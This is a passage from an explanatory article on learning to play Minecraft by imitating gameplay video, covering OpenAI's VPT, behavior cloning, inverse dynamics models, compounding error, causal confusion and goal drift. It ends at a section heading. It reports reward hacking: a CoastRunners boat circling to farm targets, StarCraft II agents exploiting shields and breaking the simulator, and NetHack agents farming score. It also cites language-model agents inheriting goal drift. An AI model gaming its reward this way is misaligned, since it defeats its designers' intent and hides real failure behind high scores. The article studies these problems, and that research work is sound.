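# Learning from gameplay video instead of writing a reward function

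## Reward functions and learning from recordings

A computer program can learn to play a game by imitating recordings of people playing it. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which programmers write a reward function, a rule that scores what happens in the game, and the program learns by trial and error to raise its score. This works well for games such as chess and Go, whose rules define winning. An open-ended game such as Minecraft has no ready-made score, because players choose their own goals, such as finding diamonds or building a cathedral. Researchers have therefore turned to the many gameplay videos that players post online. In the best-known attempt, *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI researchers trained a program to play Minecraft using about 70,000 hours of such video.

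### Policies and rewards

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a game or a kitchen. At each moment it receives an observation, such as the current image on the screen, and picks an action, such as a keypress. Its policy, written π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), gives the probability of each action a_t at time t given all observations up to t. A reward function assigns a number to what happens in the environment. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many attempts so that the total of these numbers tends to rise.

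*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a household robot that has to put away a mug. Suppose the robot receives +1 for putting the mug in the sink and −1 for breaking it. Suppose also that a slow grip succeeds nine times in ten, a quick grab succeeds six times in ten, and every failure breaks the mug. The average reward is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the slow grip and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the quick grab. The robot doesn't know these averages at the start. It tries both grips, and after each round of attempts the training algorithm makes the actions that received more reward more likely, until the robot uses the slow grip nearly every time.

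The robot has access only to the reward numbers, not to the owner's wish for a tidy kitchen. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the designer rewards it for reducing visible clutter, it may learn to put things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

### What a written reward leaves out

The instruction "build a nice house" is hard to turn into a reward function in Minecraft, whose world consists of cubic blocks that players dig up and put down. If a programmer rewards every block placed, a long wall of dirt scores well. If the reward requires walls, a roof and a door, a dark dirt box qualifies. Counting windows as well would favor a box made almost entirely of windows. A program can easily check each of these conditions, but the agent can meet them all without building anything the person who gave the instruction would call nice. Whether a house is nice depends on its proportions, its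 site, the houses nearby and the viewer's taste. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, included house-building as a task because they expected its reward to be hard to write. The agent has to match the style of an existing village and leave the village undamaged. Baker and colleagues also give house-building as an example of a task that is difficult to specify by reward.

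Shah and colleagues attribute the problem to how a learning algorithm uses the reward function. A designer writes the function with certain situations in mind, so it is evidence, perhaps incomplete, of what she wants. But the algorithm treats it as the full definition of the best behavior in every situation, including those she didn't consider.

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats if possible, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock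 over the same three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a reward function through behavior its designer did not intend. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) proposes a narrower definition, under which pursuing a stand-in reward counts as reward hacking only if it makes the system worse at the true objective once the system leaves some reference range of behavior. CoastRunners seems to fit this definition too. Among people who are trying to race, hitting more targets plausibly goes along with racing properly, and the system's behavior in the lagoon is outside the range of what those people do.

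DeepMind (2020) classed the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn than a single reward at the end would. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the designer gives each state of the game a fixed value and rewards the agent with the difference between the new state's value and the old one's. With a potential-based reward and no discount on later rewards, a boat that circles back to the state it started from gets a total of zero for the lap, because its gains and losses cancel. But the targets in CoastRunners reappeared, so the boat got more reward on every lap.

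The layout of the water mattered as much as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been placed a little differently or there had been no lagoon. A designer therefore cannot judge a reward function without also looking at the environment.

A programmer can watch the agent and repair the reward rule, and sometimes that is enough. In one case collected by Dharna and colleagues, Whidden's agent for the game Pokémon Red earned reward for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. It stayed in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new images, until Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new. Repair went less smoothly in the battle game StarCraft II, where agents earned reward for damage and learned to let enemy shields regrow so they could damage them again. After the researchers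 closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator. In both games, the researchers had a clear aim to guide their repairs. A programmer repairing a reward for nice houses has no such guide, because nobody has managed to write down what makes a house nice.

### Copying the players

The first possible remedy Clark and Amodei list is learning from demonstrations. They reasoned that the vast majority of people would try to finish the race, so an agent that imitated people would do the same without anyone specifying a reward.

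The simplest form of this is behavior cloning: training a policy by supervised learning to predict the action a recorded player took next. The training data are pairs of observations and actions. At each moment of a recording the policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to make the following sum as small as possible:

−Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

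Here a_t is the action the player took. Each term in the sum is close to zero when the policy gives that action a probability near 1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

Suppose that 100 recordings reach the same fork in a path, that nothing earlier distinguishes them, and that 70 of the players go left. The training loss is smallest when the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.7. A cloned policy therefore reproduces the proportions in its data, including the bad turns, and cannot prefer the better path. But it can learn without playing the game itself. Baker and colleagues count this as an advantage, because training doesn't depend on the agent finding something useful by chance. Cloning does need a record of the players' actions, and online videos show the screen but not the keypresses, so VPT first had to infer the actions.

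Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a reward function under which the players' behavior would have been a good choice, then optimizes that reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for the inference in 2000. Given recordings of boat races, such a method might infer a reward for finishing early. On a new course with a short cut that no recorded player ever took, an agent with this reward could discover the short cut by trial and beat the people it learned from. A cloned policy would most likely steer as those players did in similar-looking water. But if the inferred reward is slightly wrong, the agent may exploit the error, as it could with a hand-written reward, and usually more than one reward fits the same recordings. VPT is behavior cloning, which does not estimate what the players wanted.

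Clark and Amodei's remedy relies on the fact that nearly all boat racers want the same thing, which isn't true of Minecraft players.

### Minecraft

According to the official Minecraft website, the game "has no set goal". It generates a new landscape of forests, mountains and caves for each world. Baker and colleagues worked with survival mode, in which a player starts with nothing and has to gather or craft every item. The player has a health bar and a hunger bar, and monsters appear in the dark. A player who dies drops everything and reappears, by default near where the game began.

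Tools in survival mode come in a fixed order, because most of the valuable materials require a tool from the tier below. The beginner's guide on the Minecraft website covers the first steps, and Baker and colleagues follow the sequence to its end:

| Item | How a player gets it |
|---|---|
| Log | Hit a tree trunk for about three seconds |
| Planks | Craft from logs, four planks to a log |
| Crafting table | Craft from four planks; its larger grid allows more complex recipes |
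| Wooden pickaxe | Craft from planks and sticks at a crafting table |
| Cobblestone | Mine stone with a wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe, furnace | Craft from cobblestone, with sticks for the pickaxe |
| Iron ingot | Mine iron ore with a stone pickaxe, then smelt it in the furnace |
| Iron pickaxe | Craft from iron ingots and sticks |
| Diamond | Mine deep underground with an iron pickaxe |
| Diamond pickaxe | Craft from three diamonds and two sticks |

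Proficient players needed a median of 50 seconds to make a crafting table, 1.2 minutes to reach wooden tools and 2.3 minutes to reach stone ones. The diamond pickaxe is far harder to make. When Baker and colleagues asked paid players to make one within 20 minutes, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. However, the order only reflects which items are needed to make others, and a player who never makes a pickaxe has not lost the game.

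The game also has villages scattered across the landscape, with houses, villagers who trade goods and, in some, chests with rare items. A player can trade, add a house to the street, empty the chests or tear down walls for building material, and the game continues in every case. A person who asked for a house in the village would presumably not want the existing houses damaged.

Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft because people pursue such a wide variety of goals in it. That variety makes imitation harder, because a large collection of recordings mixes many goals, most of them unlabeled.

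### Three jobs of a reward function

A reward function serves three purposes, and recordings that replace it may serve only one of them.

A reward function is meant to give the learner a signal to learn from. In Minecraft, an agent that uses a mouse and keyboard interface at 20 actions per second must choose the attack action 60 times in a row to collect one log, even if it is already facing a tree. Baker and colleagues put the chance that a naive random policy does this at (1/2)^60, or roughly one in a billion billion. A reward of 1 per log would express the goal "collect logs" exactly, but such an agent would learn nothing from it because in practice it would never collect a log.

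A reward function also defines success, but a good definition can be useless for training. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect this, but it happens so rarely that agents cannot learn from it, so researchers commonly train them on the game's running score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters. This raised their scores but brought them very little closer to the amulet.

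The reward also specifies which task the user wants done. An agent rewarded for collecting diamonds will dig for them even when its user wants something else. This is easy to overlook in a boat race, where users all want roughly the same thing from the agent. But a Minecraft user may want a sheep pen today and a bridge tomorrow, and two users may have different ideas of a nice house, so they need some way to tell the agent what they want.

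A video of someone building a house may show clearly how to place blocks even if the house is bad. The demonstrator, the person whose play is recorded, also made the video before the current user had asked for anything. For VPT and each later system, we need to establish which of the three jobs the recordings did and what the researchers had to add for the rest.

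## Video PreTraining: cloning 70,000 hours of Minecraft play

Online videos don't include a record of which keys the players pressed, so Baker and colleagues began with a small set of recordings that did. They trained a model on these recordings to infer actions from video, used it to label tens of thousands of hours of online play, and then trained a second model on the labeled videos by behavioral cloning.

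### Recording paid players

The researchers advertised on the freelancing site Upwork, kept applications open for a day and picked ten applicants at random, adding more later. They paid $20 an hour and didn't ask for experience with the game. Each contractor installed a modified copy of Minecraft that recorded the screen, key presses and mouse movements at every step of the game, 20 times a second. At first the researchers told contractors only to play survival mode as they normally would. Some later sessions had a task, such as collecting as much wood as possible.

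The researchers took 1,962 hours of this play, a mixture of ordinary sessions and wood-collecting that had cost about $40,000. The recordings only had to show what each key does, so it didn't matter that the players had no common goal. The forward key moves the view the same way whether the player is walking to a village or running from a zombie.

### Inferring the keys from the video

Baker and colleagues used the recordings to train an inverse dynamics model (IDM), which infers the action taken at a given moment in a video from the frames before and after it. The IDM computes p_IDM(a_t | o_1, …, o_T), the probability of each action a_t at time t given all T frames of a clip, whereas a policy gets only the frames up to o_t.

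The later frames make the task much easier. If one frame shows a forest and the next shows the player's inventory, a model given both can infer that the player pressed the inventory key. A policy given only the forest must predict whether the player is about to open the inventory, which depends on what she plans to do. OpenAI gives the same reason in its announcement of VPT, saying that cloning requires inferring what the person wants to do and how to accomplish it. When Baker and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the contractor data, the IDM was about a hundred times more data-efficient.

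The IDM takes in 128 frames at a time, which is 6.4 seconds of play. The researchers shrank each frame to 128 by 128 pixels, the smallest size at which they could still make out the game's menus. The network's first layer combines each frame with the two before and the two after it, and they found this layer extremely important.

On contractor recordings held back from training, the IDM predicted 90.6 percent of keypresses correctly. Its mouse predictions accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the real movements (an R² of 0.97). Nobody can run the same check on the online videos, because the true keys are unknown.

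The IDM gets nearly one keypress in ten wrong, and its labels become the clone's training data. To find out how much these errors matter, Baker and colleagues trained several IDMs on increasing amounts of contractor data, had each one label the same set of early-game videos, and cloned a policy from each set of labels. The clones crafted nothing unless the IDM had at least 10 hours of data, and made crafting tables only when it had at least 50. Beyond 100 hours, or about $2,000 worth of play, more data brought little or no further gain. Better labels would therefore probably not have improved the clones much.

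A pseudo-label is an action label that comes from a model instead of the player. To label a long video, the researchers moved the IDM's 128-frame window along it 64 frames at a time. The IDM has few later frames to use near the end of a window, so they kept only the middle 64 labels from each window. Every pseudo-label is therefore based on at least 1.6 seconds of play after the action, except in the last frames of a video.

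Other projects get their labels differently. *Pixels to Play* (2025) describes robotics work in which the IDM learns its own codes for actions to help predict the next frame, and researchers then map those codes to motor commands. The dataset for *NitroGen* comes from videos that show the player's gamepad inputs on screen.

### Choosing which videos to copy

Baker and colleagues found their videos by searching for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", "let's play minecraft episode 1" and "minecraft gameplay no webcam". They rejected any video whose title or description contained certain terms, including the names of game consoles, "multiplayer", "timelapse", "animation" and "how to install". This left about 270,000 hours of video.

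They then filtered the videos for survival mode footage with nothing laid over the picture. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk sorted 8,800 sample images into clean survival mode, survival mode with additions such as the player's face or a subscribe button, and everything else. The workers could recognize survival mode by its health and hunger bars, which are missing in creative mode, where players have unlimited blocks. The researchers trained a classifier on these answers and ran it on three frames per second of video. They kept videos in which at least 80 percent of the frames were clean and extracted the clean stretches of five seconds or more. This left about 70,000 hours, roughly a quarter of the total.

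Baker and colleagues did all this to get videos that resembled the game in which they would test the policy, and to save computing time. They thought that with enough data and a large enough model, a policy cloned from unfiltered video would probably still play well in a clean game.

The choice of videos nevertheless determined much of what the policy would do. Searches for beginners' guides and first episodes favor the opening of a new game, when players cut down trees and make their first tools. A policy cloned from these videos will therefore tend to start a new game by looking for a tree, even though nobody wrote a reward for collecting wood. Excluding multiplayer videos leaves the policy with few examples of people working around one another's buildings, and excluding creative mode leaves it with fewer examples of people playing only to build.

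The filters screened for a clean picture but not for quality of play, so an hour of clean footage of aimless digging counted as much as an hour of skilled building.

Another filter removed frames in which the player pressed no key and did not move the mouse. Baker and colleagues call this a null action, and it accounts for 35 percent of players' actions in the game. Players may be waiting for something to finish, or they may be away from the keyboard. The researchers added the filter because their early clones idled far more than people do.

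### The cloning loss

The researchers trained the policy on the filtered videos and their pseudo-labels by solving

min_θ Σ_t −log π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), with a_t ∼ p_IDM(a_t | o_1, …, o_T)

This is the ordinary behavior-cloning loss, except that each action a_t is a pseudo-label drawn (∼) from the IDM's probabilities. The sum runs over the T frames of a video, and min_θ means that training adjusts the policy network's weights θ to make the sum as small as possible.

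A frame adds 0.69 to the sum if the policy gives the labeled action a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Seventy thousand hours at 20 actions a second come to about five billion frames, all weighted equally, so a frame in which the player keeps walking across a field counts as much as one in which she decides to turn toward a cave.

The resulting policy, the VPT foundation model, has half a billion weights. Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors, with 30 passes through the data.

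### An hour without a task

Baker and colleagues then had the foundation model play survival mode without giving it a task. Each episode lasted 60 minutes, or 72,000 actions, and they averaged the results over 2,500 episodes. A cloned policy's behavior under these conditions is its behavior prior.

The policy cut down trees, made planks from the logs and sometimes made a crafting table from the planks. It made sticks, picked flowers and turned them into dye. It hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, and killed the zombies that appeared at night. It could swim, cross rough ground and "pillar jump", which means rising by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underneath. When it found a village, it took rare items from the chests.

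The clone learned to collect logs early in training, although a random policy would practically never get one. For logs, the recordings therefore served the first purpose of a reward function, giving the learner something to learn from.

The recordings did not specify a task. Apart from a preliminary experiment with captions, the VPT models have no input that lets a user request one. The policy takes things from village chests because players in the videos do, and it would do so even if the user wanted the village left alone.

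The foundation model also made far fewer crafting tables than the contractors Baker and colleagues had hired, averaging 0.19 in 60 minutes of play against their 5.44. At least 81 percent of the model's hours therefore passed without a table, although a proficient player makes the first one in about 50 seconds. The model never got past the crafting table in the sequence of tools.

The two averages don't compare skill directly, because a player who leaves her crafting table behind and makes a new one at the next camp raises the contractors' average without playing any better. But a player in a new survival world needs a table for almost everything that follows, so going an hour without one is unlikely to be a choice. The policy had learned the individual steps for making a table but usually failed to complete them in sequence.

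### More video and larger models

To measure the effect of dataset size, the researchers trained policies on amounts of play ranging from one hour to the full 70,000. The more data a policy was trained on, the more logs it collected and the more it mined and crafted. Only policies trained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables. The researchers also trained every policy further on recordings of house-building, and after that only the one trained on the full dataset made stone tools.

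The policies differed in more than the amount of video. Those trained on up to 1,000 hours used contractor play with true labels, while those trained on 5,000 hours or more used online videos with pseudo-labels. The last policy also had half a billion weights, while all the others had 71 million. The stone tools could therefore be partly due to the larger model as well as the extra video.

Paying contractors $20 an hour for 70,000 hours of play would have cost $1.4 million in wages alone, so the cost argument for online video holds regardless of this comparison.

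Baker and colleagues also compared policies with 71 million, 248 million and 500 million weights. The largest was best at predicting actions in online videos it had not trained on. But when the policies played the game, the smallest did best, and it made some wooden tools, which the foundation model did not. After further training on the house-building recordings, the order reversed and the largest policy played best.

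Baker and colleagues suggest that the larger models had learned the visual quirks of online video too closely, and that the game used for testing and by their contractors may have looked slightly different. The loss figures fit this explanation. Before the extra training, the smallest of the three models predicted the contractors' actions best. After only a few steps of that training, the larger models overtook the smaller ones, even on contractor recordings unrelated to houses. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

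Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, that tiny visual differences can indeed matter this much. They cloned policies from more than 8,300 hours of play in many 3D games, and their early policies did well on recordings but badly in live play. They traced part of the problem to video compression, which affected the training frames but not the live ones, and part to a mismatch between two image-shrinking functions whose results looked identical to a person. They made the shrinking functions match and randomly varied the colors, blur and noise of the training images. With these changes, their largest policy, with 1.2 billion weights, completed a test course in 36.8 seconds on average, compared with 41.1 for the smallest, though the times varied a good deal between runs.

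VPT's cloning loss was also a poor measure of how well the model played. As training went on, the foundation model's loss on online video kept falling, but its play stopped improving about a third of the way through. Its loss on the contractors' recordings began to rise after seven passes through the data, but its play did not get worse. Baker and colleagues write that the weak link between loss and performance often made progress "slow and hard-won". So the recordings could not replace a reward function as a measure of performance either. A low loss shows that a policy predicts people's key presses well, but the researchers still had to count logs and crafting tables to find out whether it could play.

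### Compounding error

One reason a cloned policy can predict a player's actions well but play poorly is that its own actions affect what it sees next. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a model will be used on examples like those it was trained on. Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this assumption fails for imitation. If the policy turns left where the player would have turned right, the next frame may show a place that isn't in the recordings. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from its training data.

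Their result bounds the damage. Suppose a task lasts H steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step, and the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step. The policy's total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most about

min{H, εH²}

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the loss grows with the square of the episode length H, using a policy that never recovers from a mistake. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it then loses the reward for the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Multiplying these two and summing over t gives an expected loss of roughly εH²/2 for small ε.

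With one mistake per thousand actions, such a policy loses on average about 5 steps of a 100-step task and about 19 steps of a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. Over 1,000 steps, roughly the time it takes to make a crafting table, it loses about 370, compared with only one if it could recover immediately from every mistake.

The bound describes the worst case. Once ε exceeds 1/H, the bound is H, which allows for a policy that goes wrong at every step. For an hour of Minecraft, that threshold is one mistake in 72,000 actions. The foundation model surely makes more mistakes than that, yet it still cuts trees and hunts, so most mistakes in the game must be recoverable. A player who walks past one tree, for example, soon comes to another. Others, such as walking into lava, are much harder to recover from. The videos probably help too, since beginners make many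 mistakes and the recordings include what they did next. The bound also assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and Minecraft players don't.

How fast errors grow depends on the environment. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) covers continuous control, in which actions are quantities such as forces instead of keypresses. In continuous control, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Whether it does depends on the system's stability, or how sensitive it is to a small disturbance.

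A common remedy, called DAgger, is to run the policy and ask an expert what to do in the situations it reaches. Yue and colleagues used a version of this. A person watched the policy play, took the controls when it got stuck, steered it back to a normal situation and handed back control. The researchers then trained the policy on the person's actions. These corrections made up less than 1 percent of their labeled data. Online videos can't supply such corrections, because the people in the videos never faced the policy's mistakes. VPT's foundation model never played the game during training, so nobody corrected it.

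### Causal confusion

A policy can also predict the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A gets the view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, while model B gets the same view with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only model B drives well. Model A has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light doesn't come on until the car brakes.

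This mistake is called causal confusion. The policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the mistake, because a human is driving in those too and the light still predicts the braking. An experimenter could reveal it by switching the light on by hand, which would make model A brake but not the human driver.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several standard control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, they printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen. A policy trained with the symbol predicted held-out actions better than one trained without it, but scored worse when it played. They also cited figures from a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one without it. When driving, however,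 the policy given the path needed an average of 2.94 interventions, compared with 1.30 for the other policy, and had 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38.

Their remedy is to train a policy that can work with any subset of the inputs, then identify the subset that contains the real causes. They do this either by asking an expert about selected situations or by letting the policy act and comparing the rewards it collects. In open-ended Minecraft, the second option would require a reward function, which cloning was supposed to replace.

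A mistake in preparing the data can have a similar effect. *Game-TARS* (2025), a ByteDance paper about an agent that plays many games, describes recordings in which the action labels lagged slightly behind the frames, so the frame paired with an action already showed its result. A policy trained on such data can become an inverse dynamics model, which works out what the player has just done and is of little use for deciding what to do next.

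### Why the early models stood still

The early VPT clones often took null actions in "upwards of 95%" of frames, compared with 35% for people. Baker and colleagues describe the problem and the filter that reduced it. Causal confusion is a plausible explanation, but it is an interpretation that they don't make themselves.

VPT's policy does not receive its previous action as an input, but it can infer that action from the frames. If nothing on the screen has moved, the player was probably idle. A policy with access to past observations learns to repeat the last action, because that usually predicts the next action in the recordings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. The problem gets worse at high frame rates, as Yue and colleagues note, and VPT runs at 20 frames a second.

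However, copying alone would not be enough to produce 95 percent. If a player's idle spells average 20 frames, or one second, and she is idle 35 percent of the time, her active spells average about 37 frames. A policy that copied both lengths correctly would also be idle 35 percent of the time. To be idle 95 percent of the time with the same active spells, a policy would have to stand still for an average of about 700 frames, or 35 seconds, at a stretch. It would therefore have to badly underestimate the chance of starting to move again.

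The *Game-TARS* experiments show how a policy could come to do that. In ByteDance's recordings, more than 90 percent of actions repeated the previous one. The ordinary cloning loss weights every frame equally, so repeated actions dominate it and the policy learns little about the moments when a player changes actions. A model trained with this loss predicted 59 percent of all actions correctly but only 12 percent of the non-repeated ones. The researchers then gave a new action a weight of 1, its first repetition ½, the next ¼ and so on. Overall accuracy fell to 47 percent, but accuracy on non-repeated actions rose to 39 percent. The agent's success rate in combat tasks also rose, from 14.5 to 22.2 percent. *Game-TARS* attributes the original problem to causal confusion and treats VPT's removal of null actions as an earlier attempt to deal with it. No source comes closer to explaining VPT's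 idling this way, but these experiments used a different agent.

Baker and colleagues' experiments point to another possible cause. VPT originally used a "factored" action space, in which the policy decided separately whether to press each key. If players in some situation press only "forward" half the time and only "attack" the other half, such a policy can do no better than give each key a probability of 0.5. It then presses both keys in a quarter of cases and neither in another quarter, although the players always pressed exactly one. The researchers later switched to a policy that chooses among combinations of keys. When they compared the two designs on data without any null actions, the factored policy still produced many.

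The clones that idled in 95 percent of frames may well have had this older design, since both date from early in the project. But treating keys separately is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If such a policy had learned the correct frequency of every key and mouse movement in each recorded situation, then where players always do something, it would do nothing at most about 37 percent of the time. Even if it idled that often in all of the 65 percent of frames in which people act, that would add 24 points to the 35 percent in which they don't, for a total of 59 percent rather than 95.

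Feedback between the policy and the screen may well explain the difference. Once the policy stops, it produces a run of still frames, and in the recordings still frames are mostly followed by more idling. One could test this directly by comparing how soon people and the policy start moving again after pauses of the same length, then repeating the comparison with a policy that receives only the current frame. If causal confusion is the cause, the policy without a history should idle less.

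Deleting the null actions raised crafting rates. *Game-TARS* argues that it also distorts the record of how people play, because waiting is sometimes the right thing to do. Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the filter and eventually found that removing only runs of three or more null actions was slightly better than removing all of them. By then they had already trained their largest models on data with all null actions removed.

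## Two goals behind one recording: a worked example

Better filters and more video can bring a cloned policy closer to the players it copies, but even a perfect copy has a problem if those players had different goals. The example below uses invented numbers to show how large the problem can get.

Suppose that 1,000 recorded Minecraft players are gathering wood, and nothing on the screen shows what the wood is for. Of these players, 700 want to build a house and 300 want to mine, but the recordings show only what they do. The house-builders dig down next with probability 0.1, perhaps because they need dirt for a wall. The miners dig down with probability 0.8.

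### A probability that fits no player

On average, 70 of the house-builders and 240 of the miners dig, so 310 of the 1,000 recordings continue with a dig. As at the fork in the path, the clone reproduces the proportion in its data, so it digs 31 percent of the time. In general, if g is a player's goal and h is everything the policy has observed so far, the best possible clone is a mixture:

π(a | h) = Σ_g P(g | h) π_g(a | h)

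Here π_g describes how players with goal g act, and P(g | h) is the share of players with that goal among those whose recordings look like h. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shaking the foundations* that sampling from such a mixture is equivalent to first drawing a goal at random and then acting as a player with that goal would. At this step, the clone in effect draws the goal "mine" three times in ten, whatever its user wants.

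The agent's digging probability of 0.31 therefore matches no group of players in the recordings. Whether a user wants a house or wants to mine, the agent digs about three times as often as a person building a house and less than half as often as a miner.

A larger network would not help. The clone's average loss at this step is 0.62 nats. A policy given each player's goal could reduce it to 0.38, but the recordings up to this point don't indicate the goal.

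More recordings of the same kind would not help either, because the weights in the mixture come from the demonstrators. If 95 percent of users wanted a house, a policy weighted for them would dig 13.5 percent of the time, but the clone would still dig 31 percent of the time because 30 percent of the people in the videos were miners.

### How one dig leads to another

Policies such as the VPT foundation model also take earlier frames into account. Among the recorded players, a dig is good evidence of a plan to mine:

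P(mine | dig) = (0.3 × 0.8) / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

For simplicity, suppose that house-builders and miners each keep the same probability of digging at every later step. Then 64 percent of the players who dug once dig again, and a well-trained clone learns this figure too.

When the clone plays, it first digs because of a random draw in which digging had probability 0.31. The user still wants a house, but the clone now does what the recorded players did after digging, and most of those players were miners.

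| Digs so far, with nothing else in between | Probability of the mining goal if digs count as evidence | Chance that the next action is a dig | The same two figures if the clone's own digs don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 and 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.30 and 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.30 and 0.31 |
| 3 | above 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.30 and 0.31 |

The clone need not represent goals anywhere in its network for this to happen. It only has to predict the players well.

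Leaving the previous action out of the policy's input, as VPT does, doesn't prevent the drift. After digging, the agent is standing in a hole, and most of the players standing in holes in the recordings are miners.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from language models. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". It then predicts its next words from text that includes this guess, and people who write that Maxwell is the author usually know who the author is. The model therefore tends to repeat the claim with more confidence.

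A record of an agent drifting from its goal can also affect a model that didn't produce it. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent language models were tasked with maximizing profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. They held to this goal well under pressure to abandon it. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. This effect is related but not the same, since the earlier actions were another agent's. Those models at least had a stated goal, which the clone in the example lacks.

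### Why the agent's own action is not evidence

A low barometer reading is evidence of rain, but not if someone has pushed the needle down by hand. In causal terms, pushing the needle is an intervention. It sets a variable directly, so the variable no longer depends on its usual causes. Ortega and colleagues argue that an agent should treat its own past actions as interventions.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not told where the prize is, picks each box with probability ½. Once it has picked, it predicts the prize with certainty, because the expert never opened the wrong box. The correct probability is still ½. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, and write the correct rule with the do-operator, which marks an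 action as an intervention:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

Here θ is the location of the prize and a is the box the model picked. In Minecraft, θ is the goal, so P(mine | do(dig)) stays at 0.30.

The hidden goal is a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes the player's actions informative about one another. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) states more generally that anything that influences the expert but is hidden from the imitator becomes an unobserved confounder. The hidden goal differs from the dashboard light that de Haan and colleagues used to illustrate causal confusion. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that work on causal confusion generally assumes the observations contain the confounders, so an algorithm can look for them. A player's unspoken plan may not be in any frame.

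Ortega and colleagues tested the two ways of treating actions on a simulated five-armed slot machine. The best arm paid out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The model had to imitate an expert who chose the best arm 60 percent of the time. They published three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one, it chose arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more arms early on and mostly chose the best one by the end of all three runs.

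Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues ran a similar problem for 2,000 steps in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). The clone's success depended sharply on how noisy the expert and the feedback were. At the noise levels where it failed, it kept repeating the arm it had picked at random on the first step, so it was right in only one run out of five. A learner that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

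That last condition fails in the Minecraft example. To update the probability of a goal, an agent that counts its own actions as evidence multiplies two terms at each step:

P(action | goal) × P(what happens next | goal, action)

An agent that treats its actions as interventions drops the first term. On a slot machine, the second term still helps identify the right arm, because a wrong arm pays out less often. In Minecraft, dirt breaks the same way whatever the user wants, so the second term is equal for both goals. The probability of the mining goal therefore stays at 0.30 until the user gives some sign, and the agent digs with probability 0.31 at every step.

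A silent user could be worse off without drift. The drifting clone reproduces whole sessions in the same proportions as its data, so about seven in ten users get an agent that plays like a house-builder throughout. Without drift, every user gets an agent that keeps stopping work on the house to dig.

The advantage of treating the agent's actions as interventions appears once the user gives a hint. Suppose she hands the agent a door, which she is four times as likely to do if she wants a house, and the agent can use this as evidence. An agent that has kept the probability that her goal is mining at 0.30 lowers it to 0.10. An agent that has counted one of its own digs as evidence ends up at 0.46, or at 0.87 if it has counted two. Any system that infers a live user's goal during play has to keep its own actions out of the evidence.

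### What it takes to correct the drift

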